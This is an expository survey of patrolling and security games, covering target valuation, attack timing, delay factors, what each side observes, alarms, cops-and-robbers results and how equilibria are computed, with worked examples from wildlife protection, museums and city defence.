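The poaching example uses tracking data from six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, collected between 2002 and 2007. An algorithm groups the 3,183 recorded positions into ten clusters, and each cluster becomes a target. A target's value is its share of the positions multiplied by the number of elephants, so a cluster with 500 positions counts as 0.94 elephants. These values are a reasonable estimate of where those six animals spent their time, but a weaker guide to where a poacher would find elephants today.

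For cities, they take hospitals, schools, power lines and similar features from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and populations from the 2020 US census. If $P$ people live in the census block around a feature, its value is

$$W\,\bigl(\log(P+1)\bigr)^{\alpha}.$$

The weight $W$ depends on the type of feature, and $\alpha$ sets how much population counts. A hospital has weight 1.5, a school 1.25 and a utility pole 0.85. The logarithm dampens the effect of population. With $\alpha = 1$, a feature in a block of 10,000 people is worth only a third more than the same feature in a block of 1,000, while a hospital is worth three quarters more than a pole in the same block. The weights, which are the modeller's judgement, therefore have more influence than the population data.

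Krever and colleagues then replaced these values with random ones from the same range and solved the games again. In the poaching games, two patrols guard ten targets, and in New York's Chinatown, three patrols guard 23. The table gives the defender's expected payoff, where 0 is best, and the number of options she uses, called the support of her strategy.

| Game | Realistic values | Random values |
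|---|---|---|
| Elephants, one target per patrol | −0.390, support 6 | −0.298, support 5.0 |
| Chinatown, one target per patrol | −0.429, support 11 | −0.214, support 7.5 |
| Elephants, several targets per patrol | −0.207, support 9 | −0.253, support 1.7 |
| Chinatown, several targets per patrol | −0.408, support 14 | −0.013, support 1.0 |

Random target values made the defender's problem look simpler in all four cases, and they made her results look better in all but the elephant game with several targets per patrol. Krever and colleagues also found that some realistic games were trivial for another reason, which was that patrols could not reach certain targets from their bases, so the attacker chose those targets.

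### Wrong values and different values

Moderate errors in the values do limited harm. If every true value is at most 20 per cent higher than the defender assumed, the attacker's gain at each place is at most 20 per cent higher than she planned for. If all her values are wrong by the same proportion, her coverage does not change. She can do more harm by leaving a target unguarded because she thinks it is worthless. If the museum's manuscript is worth 6, the thief gains 6 by taking it, whereas a guard who knew its value would have limited him to 4.29.

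When the two sides disagree about what a target is worth, the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose the thief still values the crown at 10, the painting at 5 and the manuscript at 2. The museum would lose only 4 if he stole the crown, which is insured, but 9 if he stole the painting and 2 if he stole the manuscript. The thief chooses by his own values, so the guard should use those to predict his choice. If she covers the crown with probability just under 2/3 and the painting with probability just over 1/3, he slightly prefers the crown, and the museum expects to lose 1.33.

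If she applies the rule to the museum's own values instead, she covers the crown with probability 4/13 and the painting with 9/13. He again goes for the crown, and the museum expects to lose 2.77. Under this plan, the expected loss cannot exceed 2.77 whatever he wants. If she bases coverage on his values and he turns out to want the painting, the museum expects to lose 6. So the guard should rely on his values only if she has good evidence about them.

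This steering also largely explains why random games are so easy for the defender. Krever and colleagues prove that when the two sides' values are random and independent, a single guard over $n$ separate targets can reduce her expected loss to order $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their proof, she sets the coverage of target $i$ to $1-u/v_i$, where $v_i$ is the attacker's value for it, to steer him towards a target she hardly minds losing. Real values are seldom independent, because both sides usually value the same targets.

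The equilibrium depends on whether the two sides give the targets different relative values, more than on how highly each side values them overall. Krever and colleagues value an elephant at $2,350 for the poacher, from the black-market price of its ivory, and at $22,966 for the defender, from a year of tourism. This tenfold difference barely affects the equilibrium, since it multiplies all of one side's payoffs by the same number. Distance to an escape route does affect it, because it changes the targets' relative values for the poacher only. In their game, the target closest to the river is worth twice its basic value to the poacher and the furthest is worth only its basic value, while the defender's values do not change with distance.

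The same asymmetry appears when every node guards itself. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2023), in *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks*, study a version of the game where each node's loss can differ from the attacker's gain. Only the network and the attacker's values determine which nodes he attacks with positive probability. The nodes' own losses and costs affect how often he attacks each of them.

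Correct target values are not enough to predict what an attacker will do, because attackers differ in how they feel about risk. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) analyses a game with ten wildlife targets in which the defender commits to her coverage first. A poacher who cares only about his average gain picks a single target. One who dislikes risk spreads his attacks. When each patrol covers one target, the probability that he attacks his favourite falls from 1 to 0.27 with mild risk aversion and to 0.18 with strong risk aversion. The defender responds by concentrating her patrols on the targets with the most wildlife.

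## When the attacker strikes

The attacker in a patrolling game chooses a time as well as a place, but on some networks choosing the time doesn't help him. In the ring of ten galleries, he could announce in advance which three periods he will use, and the defender would still catch him only three times in ten, because he picks the gallery at random. Bui and Lidbetter show that on a road network, too, attacking at a random point limits the defender's chance of catching him equally well whether he fixes the starting time or draws it at random.

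On a single straight road, the defender's chance of catching an attacker depends heavily on whether she knows when the attack will begin. Suppose an attack takes exactly as long as driving from one end to the other. If she knows the start time, she can set off from one end at that moment and catch him wherever he is, because she reaches the other end just as the attack would finish. If he attacks a random end at a random moment of a long shift, she catches him only about half the time.

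### Six rooms and five periods

Sometimes the best time to attack depends on where the attack happens. Alpern and colleagues show this in a corridor of six rooms, with a one-off shift of five periods and attacks that take three periods. An attack can occupy periods 1–3 (early), 2–4 (middle) or 3–5 (late).

The attacker does best by choosing one of eight attacks with equal probability. Six are on an end room, 1 or 6, in any one of the three intervals, and the other two are on rooms 3 and 4 in the middle interval. No walk catches more than three of the eight, so the defender's chance of catching him is at most 3/8.

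The attacker avoids the early and late intervals in room 3 because of how the defender protects room 1. The simplest way for her to catch all three attacks on room 1 is to be there in period 3, as she is on the walk 3, 2, 1, 2, 3. This walk also puts her in room 3 in periods 1 and 5, so she catches the early and late attacks there. She is away from room 3 in periods 2 to 4, so he attacks then.

She can guarantee 3/8 by taking that walk or its mirror image, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, with probability 1/4 each. With probability 1/8 each, she takes 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or the mirror image of either. Her chances of catching him are then:

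| Room attacked | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 6 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 2 or 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

If the attacker had to use all three intervals equally often in every room, the value would rise to 13/30, or about 0.433. He could lower it to about 0.415 by favouring the middle interval in every room, but he can reach 0.375 only by choosing the time according to the room.

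In the periodic game, where the defender repeats a five-period round forever, the value is 4/11, or about 0.364. The attacker no longer gains from choosing when to strike, because the defender can start her round at a random point, which makes every interval equivalent for him. But she does worse than in the one-off game because her round must return to its starting point.

The length of the shift matters too. If the one-off shift lasted just three periods, he could start his attack at only one time, and she could catch him with probability one half by choosing at random whether to walk through rooms 1 to 3 or rooms 4 to 6. A longer one-off shift never helps her, since he can still make every attack the shorter one allowed.

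### The price of waiting

In these games an attack is worth the same whenever it succeeds, but a late supply convoy may be worth much less than a punctual one. Černý and colleagues model this with a delay factor $\gamma$. An attacker who reaches an exit uncaught at step $t$ gains $\gamma^t$, and he gains nothing if the defender catches him or the game ends first. He gains more by exiting early if $\gamma$ is below 1, and by exiting late if it is above 1, as with a raiding party that does damage for as long as it stays.

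Suppose the attacker can leave now with a 0.5 chance of getting through, or next period with a 0.6 chance. If his discount factor is $\gamma$, waiting is worth $0.6\gamma$, so he waits only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If $\gamma$ is above 1, he may wait even though his chances get worse. If his chance of getting through stays the same but he runs a risk $h$ of capture in each extra period, waiting another period is worthwhile when $\gamma(1-h) > 1$. At $\gamma = 1.1$ he accepts a risk of up to about 9 per cent per period, so the defender has to raise the risk above that to drive him out.

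The factor also affects how predictable the attacker is. Suppose he waits safely behind a gate that is his only way out, and the defender can watch the gate in only one period. The periods then act like targets worth 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, and the equalising rule from the museum example gives both players' strategies.

| Delay factor | Periods in which he may leave | Chance that she watches the first period | His expected gain |
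|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 13% | 0.87 |

Although the attacker is in a hurry, he is more likely to leave in the later of those periods than in the earlier ones. At 0.9, his chance of leaving rises from 16 per cent in the first period to 24 per cent in the fifth. Similarly, the thief tries to steal the crown less often than the painting.

Černý and colleagues computed equilibria for factors from 0.8 to 1.2 on a five-by-five grid. The defender starts in the centre, the attacker starts in a bottom corner, and the exits are the two top corners. With a low factor, the attacker rushes for an exit and takes less care to avoid capture. As the factor approaches 1, the equilibrium becomes less predictable and its support grows. Above 1, both the support and the computing time grow sharply. One would not expect this last result from the gate game,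 where the attacker could wait until the final few periods. On the grid he needs many different walks because he has to dodge the defender for as long as he stays.

They also ran the Bakhmut supply game with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 and horizons from 85 to 110 steps. Raising either generally made the strategies more complex, with the discount factor having the more noticeable effect. The evidence is eight maps of typical solutions, but simple arithmetic supports the finding. At 0.9, a ten-step detour reduces the convoy's gain by 65 per cent, so it is worthwhile only if it nearly triples the chance of getting through. At 0.99, the same detour reduces the gain by 10 per cent, and many more routes are worth considering. A longer horizon adds little at 0.9, where arriving 25 steps later leaves 7 per cent of the gain, compared with 78 per cent at 0.99.

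The defender can also use delay. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) studies break-ins to computer networks, where an attacker who needs time $T$ gains $e^{-\lambda T}$. This is a delay factor of $e^{-\lambda}$ per unit of time, and $\lambda$ can also represent the rate at which someone detects him while he works. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among controls such as firewalls and passwords. If every attempt succeeded, the attacker would take the quickest route, and the defender would do best to spread the delay evenly over a minimum cut, as with the smuggler.

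In this game, the attacker's attempts can fail, and he can switch to another control whenever he likes. In one example, he can attack a single control, which takes 2.5 units of time and always succeeds. Or he can spend 1 unit breaking a first control that gives him access to 20 others, each of which takes 0.1 units to attack and breaks with probability 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the single control is worth 0.082 to him and the 20-control option 0.177. If he treated the 20 controls as separate routes, each with its own first control to break, he would wrongly choose the single control.

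### Attacks at random times

Some attackers do not time their attacks. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025), a study of robot patrols, models one attacker who strikes a random place at a random time and another who strikes as soon as he sees a robot leave. Against an attack at a random time, the defender does best to space her visits evenly. If a theft takes 20 minutes and she visits the room exactly every 30 minutes, she catches the thief two times in three.

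| Her visits | Chance of catching the theft |
|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | 67% |
| Alternately 5 and 55 minutes apart | 42% |
| At completely random moments | 49% |

An attack can start and finish unseen during a long gap between visits. Two visits close together do not make up for this, because the second would catch mostly the same attacks as the first. Evenly spaced visits never catch an attacker who knows the defender's timetable, whereas visits at completely random times catch him 49 per cent of the time, whenever he starts.

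The duration of an attack can also be random. Mellor and colleagues describe a 2013 model by Lin and others in which each place has its own known distribution of attack durations. Average durations are then misleading. A patroller who visits a place every 20 minutes catches every theft that takes 20 minutes. If thefts take 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, the average is the same, but she catches only three in four.

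### Time to detection

A defender who maximises the chance of interception treats an attack discovered a minute too late the same as one never discovered. This makes sense for a theft, but not for the hidden listening devices that Mellor and colleagues study, so they minimise the expected time to detection instead. Their attacker may know the patrol plan and picks the site that suits him best, but he does not know where the defender is in her cycle. He is therefore equally likely to arrive at any point in it, and they average over his arrival times.

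The two objectives can require opposite plans. Suppose two sites are an hour apart, and the defender recognises an attack as soon as she arrives.

| Her plan | Chance of intercepting a 20-minute attack | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at one site, chosen at random | 1/2 | No limit, if he attacks the other site |
| Drive back and forth | 1/6 | 1 hour |

The defender cannot reach both sites within 20 minutes, so no plan intercepts more than half the attacks, and driving between the sites does not help her intercept more. She does have to drive between them, however, if the aim is to find a listening device.

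When she also needs time to search, Mellor and colleagues give a formula for the expected time to detection. Suppose she searches a site for a time $x$ in each round, is away for a time $y$, and would find an attack there at rate $\lambda$ while searching. The round lasts $c = x + y$, and the expected time is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{y}{c}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{y}{1-e^{-\lambda x}} - \frac{y}{2}\right).$$

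The first term is the time she spends searching while the attack is under way, and the rest is the time she is elsewhere. $1-e^{-\lambda x}$ is the chance that a single visit finds an attack in progress. With shorter visits she misses more attacks and has to come back for them, while longer visits leave the other sites unguarded for longer.

For two sites one hour apart, with a detection rate of one per hour at each, the best visit lasts 2.7 hours. The expected time to detection is 3.3 hours, compared with 2 hours if travel took no time. If the sites are three hours apart, the best visit lasts 3.7 hours, but the share of time the defender spends searching still falls from 73 to 55 per cent.

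The defender can also save time by repeating short trips before making a long one. In one example, four sites form two pairs that are far apart. If she visits each site once per round, the expected time is 21.4. If she visits each site twice per round, going back and forth within one pair before crossing to the other, the expected time drops to 16.5.

### Events and ferries

A place can be worth more at some times than at others. The time-expanded graph can represent this because Černý and colleagues let each time step have its own places and connections, so a modeller can, for example, open a door only in the daytime. The final column of points in their graph also records when the attacker reached an exit. They use this to apply the delay factor, and a modeller can use it to make a target's value depend on the time of the attack.

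Suppose a stadium is worth 10 during a match and 2 at other times, while a railway station is always worth 5. The defender can guard one of them at a time. During the match, the two are worth the same as the crown and the painting, so she guards the stadium with probability 2/3 and the station with probability 1/3, which limits the attacker's expected gain to 3.33. The same probabilities keep his expected gain at or below 3.33 for the rest of the day, so she can choose her post at random in the morning, using these probabilities, and stay there all day.

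If the station is worth 10 during the morning rush, the defender has to be there with probability 2/3 then to hold the attacker's expected gain to 3.33. She can still do this by spending a third of days at the station, a third at the stadium, and a third moving from the station to the stadium between the rush and the match, provided she has time for the journey. If the match begins just as the rush ends, he can choose at random between attacking the station at the last moment of the rush and attacking the stadium at the first moment of the match. She can protect only one of the two, so his expected gain rises to 5.

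A ferry is a moving target, so its position at each step matters as well as its value. Suppose two ferries leave opposite banks together, cross in ten minutes and pass each other halfway. An attack takes four minutes, and the defender has one patrol boat, as fast as the ferries. If she escorts a ferry chosen at random, she catches any attack in progress when the two pass, whichever ferry it is on. The attacker should start either in the first minute, so that he finishes before they pass, or soon after they pass. She then catches him half the time, and she can do no better, because at the start of the crossing the other ferry is too far away to reach in time.

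### Drones that strike one target after another

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who strikes several targets in sequence. The city is a network of places with different values. Each attacking drone carries a limited number of charges and has enough battery for a limited number of steps, including those spent hovering. The defender has her own drones. She does not know where an attacking drone is until its first strike, but can track it from then on. The attacker cannot see her drones, and loses any drone that meets one of them.

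The defender aims to limit the damage, not to catch the drones as quickly as possible. If she knew a drone's route, she would head for the first target on it that she could reach in time to stop the drone there. Suppose a drone has just made its first strike and will reach its next three targets, worth 3, 5 and 6, after 2, 5 and 8 steps. She needs 4, 4 and 2 steps to reach them. She is too late for the first of these, but by going to the second she saves both it and the third, worth 11 together. If she went to the third, which is nearest to her, she would save only 6.

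The defender usually does not know the drone's route, and she may do better to take a longer path to the same target if it also blocks other routes the drone could use. Mutzari and colleagues therefore have her aim for the first target she can protect rather than the earliest point at which she could catch the drone.

The first strike reveals the attacking drone, so the defender may stop the second. If the drone can reach two targets in either order, it should therefore strike the more valuable one first. The attacker can also partly ignore the defender when she is spread thinly. If a defending drone is in a given neighbourhood with probability $\lambda$, he can discard any plan there that would earn at most $1-\lambda$ times as much as his best plan if the neighbourhood were undefended. With $\lambda = 0.2$, this rules out every plan that falls at least 20 per cent short of the best one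 by that measure.

The defender has to randomise before the first strike, when she knows least. In a small example with three neighbourhoods and two drones on each side, one attacking drone can always hit two valuable targets if the defender fixes her placement. If she picks two of three central points at random and stations a drone at each, every neighbourhood has a defending drone nearby with probability 2/3.

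Drone attacks are short, which keeps the number of possible plans manageable. Mutzari and colleagues cite a study that tracked drones over The Hague for eight months and found that flights lasted about five minutes on average and twelve at most. For whole cities, they divide the map into neighbourhoods and assign at most one defending drone to each. They prove that this is close to optimal under several conditions, including that no drone can reach a valuable target in a neighbourhood from outside it on a single battery.

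## What each side can observe

In the drone game, the defender sees the attacker only after his first strike, and the attacker never sees the defender. In most of the earlier games, neither side sees the other.

An attacker may know nothing about the defender's patrol, he may know the probabilities with which she chooses it, or he may also see where she is. Suppose she guards the ring of ten galleries against three-period attacks by walking round it from a random gallery. She catches him three times in ten, whether he knows nothing or knows how she picks her starting gallery. If he can see her, he can always avoid her by robbing a gallery five steps away, because he finishes before she gets there.

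### Knowing the probabilities

By the minimax theorem, the defender in a zero-sum game loses nothing by committing to her probabilities and letting the attacker learn them, as long as they are optimal. If they are not, as when the guard with two doors favours the front, the attacker can exploit them. A museum can therefore publish how it draws up its rota, provided it keeps tonight's rota secret.

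This is why many patrolling papers let the defender move first without asking whether the attacker knows her plan. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* notes that in a zero-sum game, her best strategy as leader is the one that guarantees her the highest payoff. According to *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game*, this strategy is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides choose at once.

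Commitment can help the defender a lot when the two sides value the targets differently. When the museum had insured its crown, the guard drew the thief to the crown by committing to cover it slightly less than 2/3 of the time, and the museum's expected loss was only 1.33.

If both sides choose at once, her choice cannot influence his. If he were certain to try for the crown, she would always guard it, and he would do better to try for the painting. In equilibrium she covers the crown with probability 2/3 and the painting with probability 1/3. He tries for the crown with probability 9/13 and the painting with probability 4/13, and the museum's expected loss is 2.77.

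Commitment halves the guard's loss here, but only if the thief believes she will keep to it. Once he has set out for the crown, she would prefer to abandon her commitment and guard the crown all night. If he suspects this, he will act as if both sides chose at the same time. She therefore gains if he watches the museum for a few weeks and sees that she follows the probabilities she committed to.

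### Watching her move

Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni gave the attacker more information in what they called patrolling security games. He knows the defender's probabilities, sees her position at every step, and decides each time whether to strike or wait. The defender cannot observe him until she catches him.

A defender can do as well against an attacker who sees her as against one who doesn't. Suppose four rooms form a ring and an attack takes two periods. If she walks round the ring in one direction from a random start, she has a one-half chance of catching an attacker who cannot see her, but she never catches one who strikes a room just as she leaves it. If she instead tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise, she catches either attacker half the time. Whenever and wherever he strikes, exactly one of her next two steps could take her to his room, and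 it does so with probability one half.

With three rooms, all connected to each other, the defender does worse when the attacker can see her. If he can't, she can guarantee a 2/3 chance of catching him by walking round the rooms. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues, 2015) gives the best patrol against an attacker who sees everything. On odd steps, she goes to room A with probability 0.618 and otherwise to room C. On even steps, she goes to room B with probability 0.618 and otherwise to room C. Her choice doesn't depend on where she is, so seeing her doesn't help him. If he attacks A or B, she has one chance of 0.618 to catch him. If he attacks C, she has two chances of 0.382, which together also come to 0.618.

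| Her patrol of the three rooms | Catches an attacker who cannot see her | Catches one who can |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit from a random start | 0.667 | 0 |
| Every room equally likely at each step | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| The patrol of Brázdil and colleagues | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Brázdil and colleagues also prove an upper bound for every network. If an attack on room $i$ takes $m_i$ periods, no patrol can be sure of catching a watching attacker with probability above

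$$\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/m_i}.$$

When every attack takes $m$ periods, the bound is $m/n$. The defender can reach it if every room is connected to every other and, for each duration $k$, the number of rooms with that duration is a multiple of $k$.

For example, suppose attacks take two periods in two of five rooms and three periods in the other three. The bound is 1/2. She numbers the rooms in each group and keeps a separate rotation for each. Both rotations advance at every step, whether or not she visits the room whose turn it is. At each step she tosses a coin to choose a group and goes to the room whose turn it is in that group. Every attack lasts long enough for its room to come up exactly once, and she visits the room on that turn with probability 1/2. If she instead chose among all five rooms with equal probability at every step, she could guarantee only a 9/25 chance of catching the attack.

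She has to keep count of the steps for this to work. Earlier papers claimed that a defender who remembered enough of her recent visits could always do as well as one who remembered everything. Brázdil and colleagues show that this is false for these five rooms, however many recent visits she remembers. For example, if the coin sends her to the two quick rooms many times in a row, her memory of those visits does not tell her which of the other three rooms is next.

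### The uniformed patroller

Few attackers can see the whole area being patrolled. A mugger in a subway car can see only whether a policeman is in his own car. In the 1970s, New York put a uniformed policeman on every ten-car train, and at first he walked from one end to the other and back. If he spent one period in each car, a mugger in an end car who struck as soon as he left had 17 periods before the policeman returned.

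*The Uniformed Patroller Game* analyses this kind of attacker on a star, in which the defender has a base and can reach any of $n$ places from it in one step. The attacker waits at one of the places and sees her only when she is there. He chooses a delay $d$ and attacks in the $d$-th consecutive period that she is away. If she comes back sooner, he starts counting again. She uses a memoryless patrol, in which the probabilities of her next step depend only on where she is.

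When the attack duration $m$ is odd, her best patrol is a random walk that never pauses. She goes to a random place, returns to the base, and immediately goes to a random place again. The value is

$$V = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{(m-1)/2}.$$

With four places and attacks of five periods, she catches him with probability 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. If she is at the base when the attack starts, she visits places in its second and fourth periods; if she is at another place, she does so in the third and fifth. Either way she has two chances to pick his place, so his delay makes no difference. Pausing at the base could only lose her a visit. An attacker who could always see her would do no better against this walk.

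Attacks that last an even number of periods are different. If an attack takes two periods, the patroller catches the attacker only if she is at the base in the first and goes to his place in the second. He therefore wants to start when she is least likely to be at the base. She is certain to be there in the first period after she leaves him, because all her routes pass through it. In the second, she may have gone on to another place. By the third, she will have come back, so she is more likely to be at the base again.

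If she never paused, she would always be at another place in the second period, and he could attack without risk. She has to pause at the base often enough to make that period dangerous too. If she goes to each place with probability $p$, her chance of catching him there is

$$\frac{p\,(1-np)}{1-p},$$

and the best value of $p$ makes this $2n-1-2\sqrt{n(n-1)}$. With four places, she should stay at the base 46 per cent of the time. The table gives the results of that patrol.

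| Period of her absence in which he strikes | Chance that she is at the base | Chance that she catches him |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 13.4% |
| Second | 54% | 7.2% |
| Third | 77% | 10.3% |
| Fourth | 66% | 8.8% |

The paper proves that on a star with any number of places, attacking in the second period is optimal for every attack duration. But an earlier version of *The Uniformed Patroller Game* finds by computation that an attacker should wait until the fourth period to start a two-period attack on an end room in a row of four rooms.

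A uniform greatly reduces the defender's chance of catching a short attack. In plain clothes, the same defender would catch the two-period attacker 25 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent, and the ratio between these chances approaches four as the number of places grows. For long attacks of odd duration the loss is smaller, about $1/m$ of her chance when there are many places. The paper suggests that police may wear uniforms to deter attacks, which its model cannot show because the attacker always strikes. It also cites a 2019 model by Lin in which uniforms do not hurt the defender. In that model, several patrollers go round a perimeter, and one who has passed the attacker never returns, so learning that she has just left does not help him much.

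Some of the uniformed patroller's loss comes from her lack of memory. The earlier version lets her remember whether she has just arrived at the base or has already paused there. With three places and two-period attacks, this raises her chance of catching the attacker from 0.101 to 0.136. She pauses with probability 0.35 when she has just arrived, but only 0.09 if she has already paused. Without memory, she sometimes pauses several times in a row, which gains her little.

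This small game is also an exception to the rule that a defender loses nothing by committing first in a zero-sum game. If the attacker had to choose his probabilities first, he could not hold her down to 0.136. The minimax theorem requires that she can mix her plans freely, but a random choice between two fixed-odds patrols is usually not itself a fixed-odds patrol. A defender restricted to such patrols can therefore do worse by committing first.

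### Patrols as Markov chains

A memoryless patrol is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Such patrols are appealing partly because they are easy to write down and to program into a robot. *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* studies them against an attacker who sees everything, with attack durations that can differ between nodes. The defender catches the attacker at node $i$ if she gets there within $\tau_i$ steps after the attack begins.

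On a star, the best patrol again returns to the base after every visit and never pauses there. In the worst case, the defender has $\tau_i/2$ chances to pick his place, rounded down. If she picks place $i$ with probability $q_i$ each time, she catches him there with probability

$$1-(1-q_i)^{\lfloor \tau_i/2\rfloor},$$

and she chooses the $q_i$ to make this the same at every place. Suppose a theft takes two steps in one room and four in each of two others. She should choose the quick room 46 per cent of the time and the others 27 per cent each, which gives her a 46 per cent chance of catching him anywhere. If she chose all three equally, he would attack the quick room and she would catch him only a third of the time.

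On a star, a lock that lengthens the quick theft from two steps to three is useless, because the extra step falls when the patroller is at the base or on a wasted visit. Lengthening the theft to four steps gives her a second chance to catch the thief.

If she spends a long-run share $\pi_i$ of her time at node $i$, she also can't guarantee catching an attack there with probability above $\pi_i\tau_i$. This limit holds on any network. In the example, she reaches it in the quick room, where she spends 23 per cent of her time and an attack lasts two steps, so she catches an attack there with probability 46 per cent.

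### Alarms

An alarm gives the defender some information about the attacker, but often doesn't identify the target. A drone camera, for example, can spot a pickup truck in a closed part of a reserve without showing where the poachers are heading. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* models this by giving each target a list of possible signals, with a probability for each. When the defender receives a signal, she works out which targets may be under attack and chooses a route that reaches some of them in time.

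Suppose four wings open onto a lobby and an attack takes four steps. A defender in the lobby can reach one wing on the first step and another on the third. The table compares several alarms that all go off whenever an attack begins.

| Alarm | Chance that she catches him |
|---|---|
| None, with the best memoryless patrol | 44% |
| Reports an attack but not where | 50% |
| Names the right wing with probability 0.6, each wrong wing with probability 0.1, and no wing otherwise | 75% |
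| Narrows the attack down to two wings | 100% |

The vaguest alarm adds little to patrolling, and it helps by letting the defender visit two different wings. An alarm that narrows the attack down to two wings is as good as an exact one, because the defender has time to visit both.

If the alarm never fails and never goes off by mistake, the defender's best strategy is to wait in the best place for responding, instead of patrolling, and go when the alarm sounds. Moving about can only hurt her, because a watching attacker can wait until she reaches the place from which she responds worst. The paper shows that standing still remains optimal even if the alarm misses some attacks. In an example based on the Expo 2015 fair in Milan, standing still was also optimal with a false alarm rate of up to 30 per cent.

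This result depends heavily on how many attacks the alarm misses. Every missed attack on a wing succeeds if the defender never leaves the lobby. If the alarm misses most attacks, the game is almost the same as one without an alarm, and she has to patrol.

### Seeing the attacker all the time

In cops and robbers, both sides see each other and take turns moving, and the defenders aim to guarantee a catch rather than maximize its probability. The cop number of a network is the smallest number of defenders who can always catch the attacker. A tree has cop number 1, because a defender who keeps stepping towards the attacker confines him to an ever smaller part of the tree. A ring of four or more rooms has cop number 2, because the attacker can always stay two steps ahead of a single defender.

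A network is called cop-win if one defender is enough. A node is a corner if some other node is connected to it and to all its neighbours. If the attacker is on a corner, the defender is on that other node, and it is his turn, she can catch him wherever he goes. A network is cop-win exactly when one can delete corners one at a time until a single node is left. Every tree is cop-win because its dead ends are corners and can be deleted repeatedly. A ring of four nodes is not cop-win because it has no corners.

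Being able to see each other can therefore help the attacker more than the defender. On a ring of ten rooms, a lone defender never catches the attacker if they can see each other, but if neither can see the other and she moves at random for long enough, she is practically certain to run into him.

Three defenders are always enough on a planar network. For networks drawn on a surface with $g$ handles (a doughnut has one), *Cops and robber in graphs with bounded vertex cover number* (2026) quotes an upper bound of $(4g+10)/3$, which rounds down to three when $g$ is 0. For networks in general, Henri Meyniel conjectured in 1985 that the cop number, the number of defenders needed, is at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. Some networks need on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ defenders. For decades, nobody could prove even a bound of the form $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for a fixed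 $\varepsilon > 0$.

In *A proof of the weak Meyniel Conjecture*, Erde (2026) proves the conjecture with a bound of order $n^{3/4}\ln n$, and Geneson independently found essentially the same bound. The proof begins with one defender and an attacker who draws his whole walk at random from a list she knows. She predicts where he will be at some later time and goes there early. She then works backwards along his likely path, revising her prediction after each of his moves, until they meet. Erde shows that this strategy can catch him with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$.

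At least one fixed rule for responding to the attacker's moves must then catch that share of the walks on the list. Erde crosses those walks off, gives a second defender a rule for the rest, and continues until the list is empty. A team that uses all the rules at once catches any attacker, because every possible walk is caught by at least one member's rule.

The number of rules grows with the greatest distance between two nodes. In a long network, some defenders therefore first guard long shortest paths by following the attacker's image on each path, which confines him to a compact part of the network. Balancing the number of these defenders against the rest gives the exponent 3/4. Meyniel's conjecture, with exponent 1/2, remains open.

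### What an escape reveals

Even when neither side can see the other, an attacker who is still free has learned something about where the defender is. In the example with two forks in a row, the defender guards the same level at both, so an attacker who gets past the first fork knows the other level is guarded and should keep to his own. His best plan is to go up-up or down-down with equal probability, which gets him through half the time.

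Černý and colleagues use this example to prove that some games have no memoryless equilibrium, because no fixed odds at each fork can do as well. If he goes up with probability $a$ at the first fork and $b$ at the second, he escapes with probability $ab$ when she guards the lower level and $(1-a)(1-b)$ when she guards the upper. The smaller of these is at most 1/4. A program that learns to play such games must therefore consider the player's past moves as well as his current position.

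The attacker's memory is useful because the defender's choice at the first fork also determines her choice at the second. If she could change levels between the forks, she would toss a new coin at each, and he would learn nothing about the second from escaping at the first. He could then toss a new coin too, and he would escape at both forks only a quarter of the time.

Černý and colleagues conjecture that a memoryless equilibrium always exists when both players move on the same network, all destinations are worth the same, and the defender catches her opponent only by using the same edge at the same time. Their experiments are consistent with this, but they have no proof.

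## How the strategies are computed

A memoryless strategy needs only one probability for each arrow of the time-expanded graph. A player who remembers his route may need one for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the number of steps. The three-room corridor has 8,119 walks of ten steps and 54.6 million of twenty, and a payoff table for every pair of twenty-step walks would have about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> entries. A practical method therefore has to use the graph directly, without listing the walks, and how well it works depends on the payoff.

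### Many fines or one capture

The additive payoff, in which a speeding driver can collect several fines, is the easy case. Suppose the defender uses arrow $a$ with probability $f(a)$, and let $R(a,e)$ be 1 if she can catch an attacker on arrow $e$ from there and 0 otherwise. He then expects to pay

$$c(e) = \sum_a f(a)\,R(a,e)$$

on arrow $e$, and his best response is the path with the smallest total. Let $g(v)$ be the smallest total fine he can expect from point $v$ to the end of the game. She solves

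$$\max\ g(\text{start}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(u) \le c(e) + g(v) \ \text{ for every arrow } e \text{ from } u \text{ to } v,$$

with $g = 0$ at the last step. Her probabilities must also form a flow, so a total of 1 leaves the start and whatever enters a point leaves it again. This is a linear programme with one unknown per arrow and one per point. Černý and colleagues use it to prove that an equilibrium can always be found in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the graph. To play her strategy, she picks each next arrow with probability proportional to its flow.

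The method works because the average number of fines depends only on how often each player uses each arrow. The probability of at least one meeting also depends on which arrows a player combines, so the attacker at the two forks in a row has to keep to one level.

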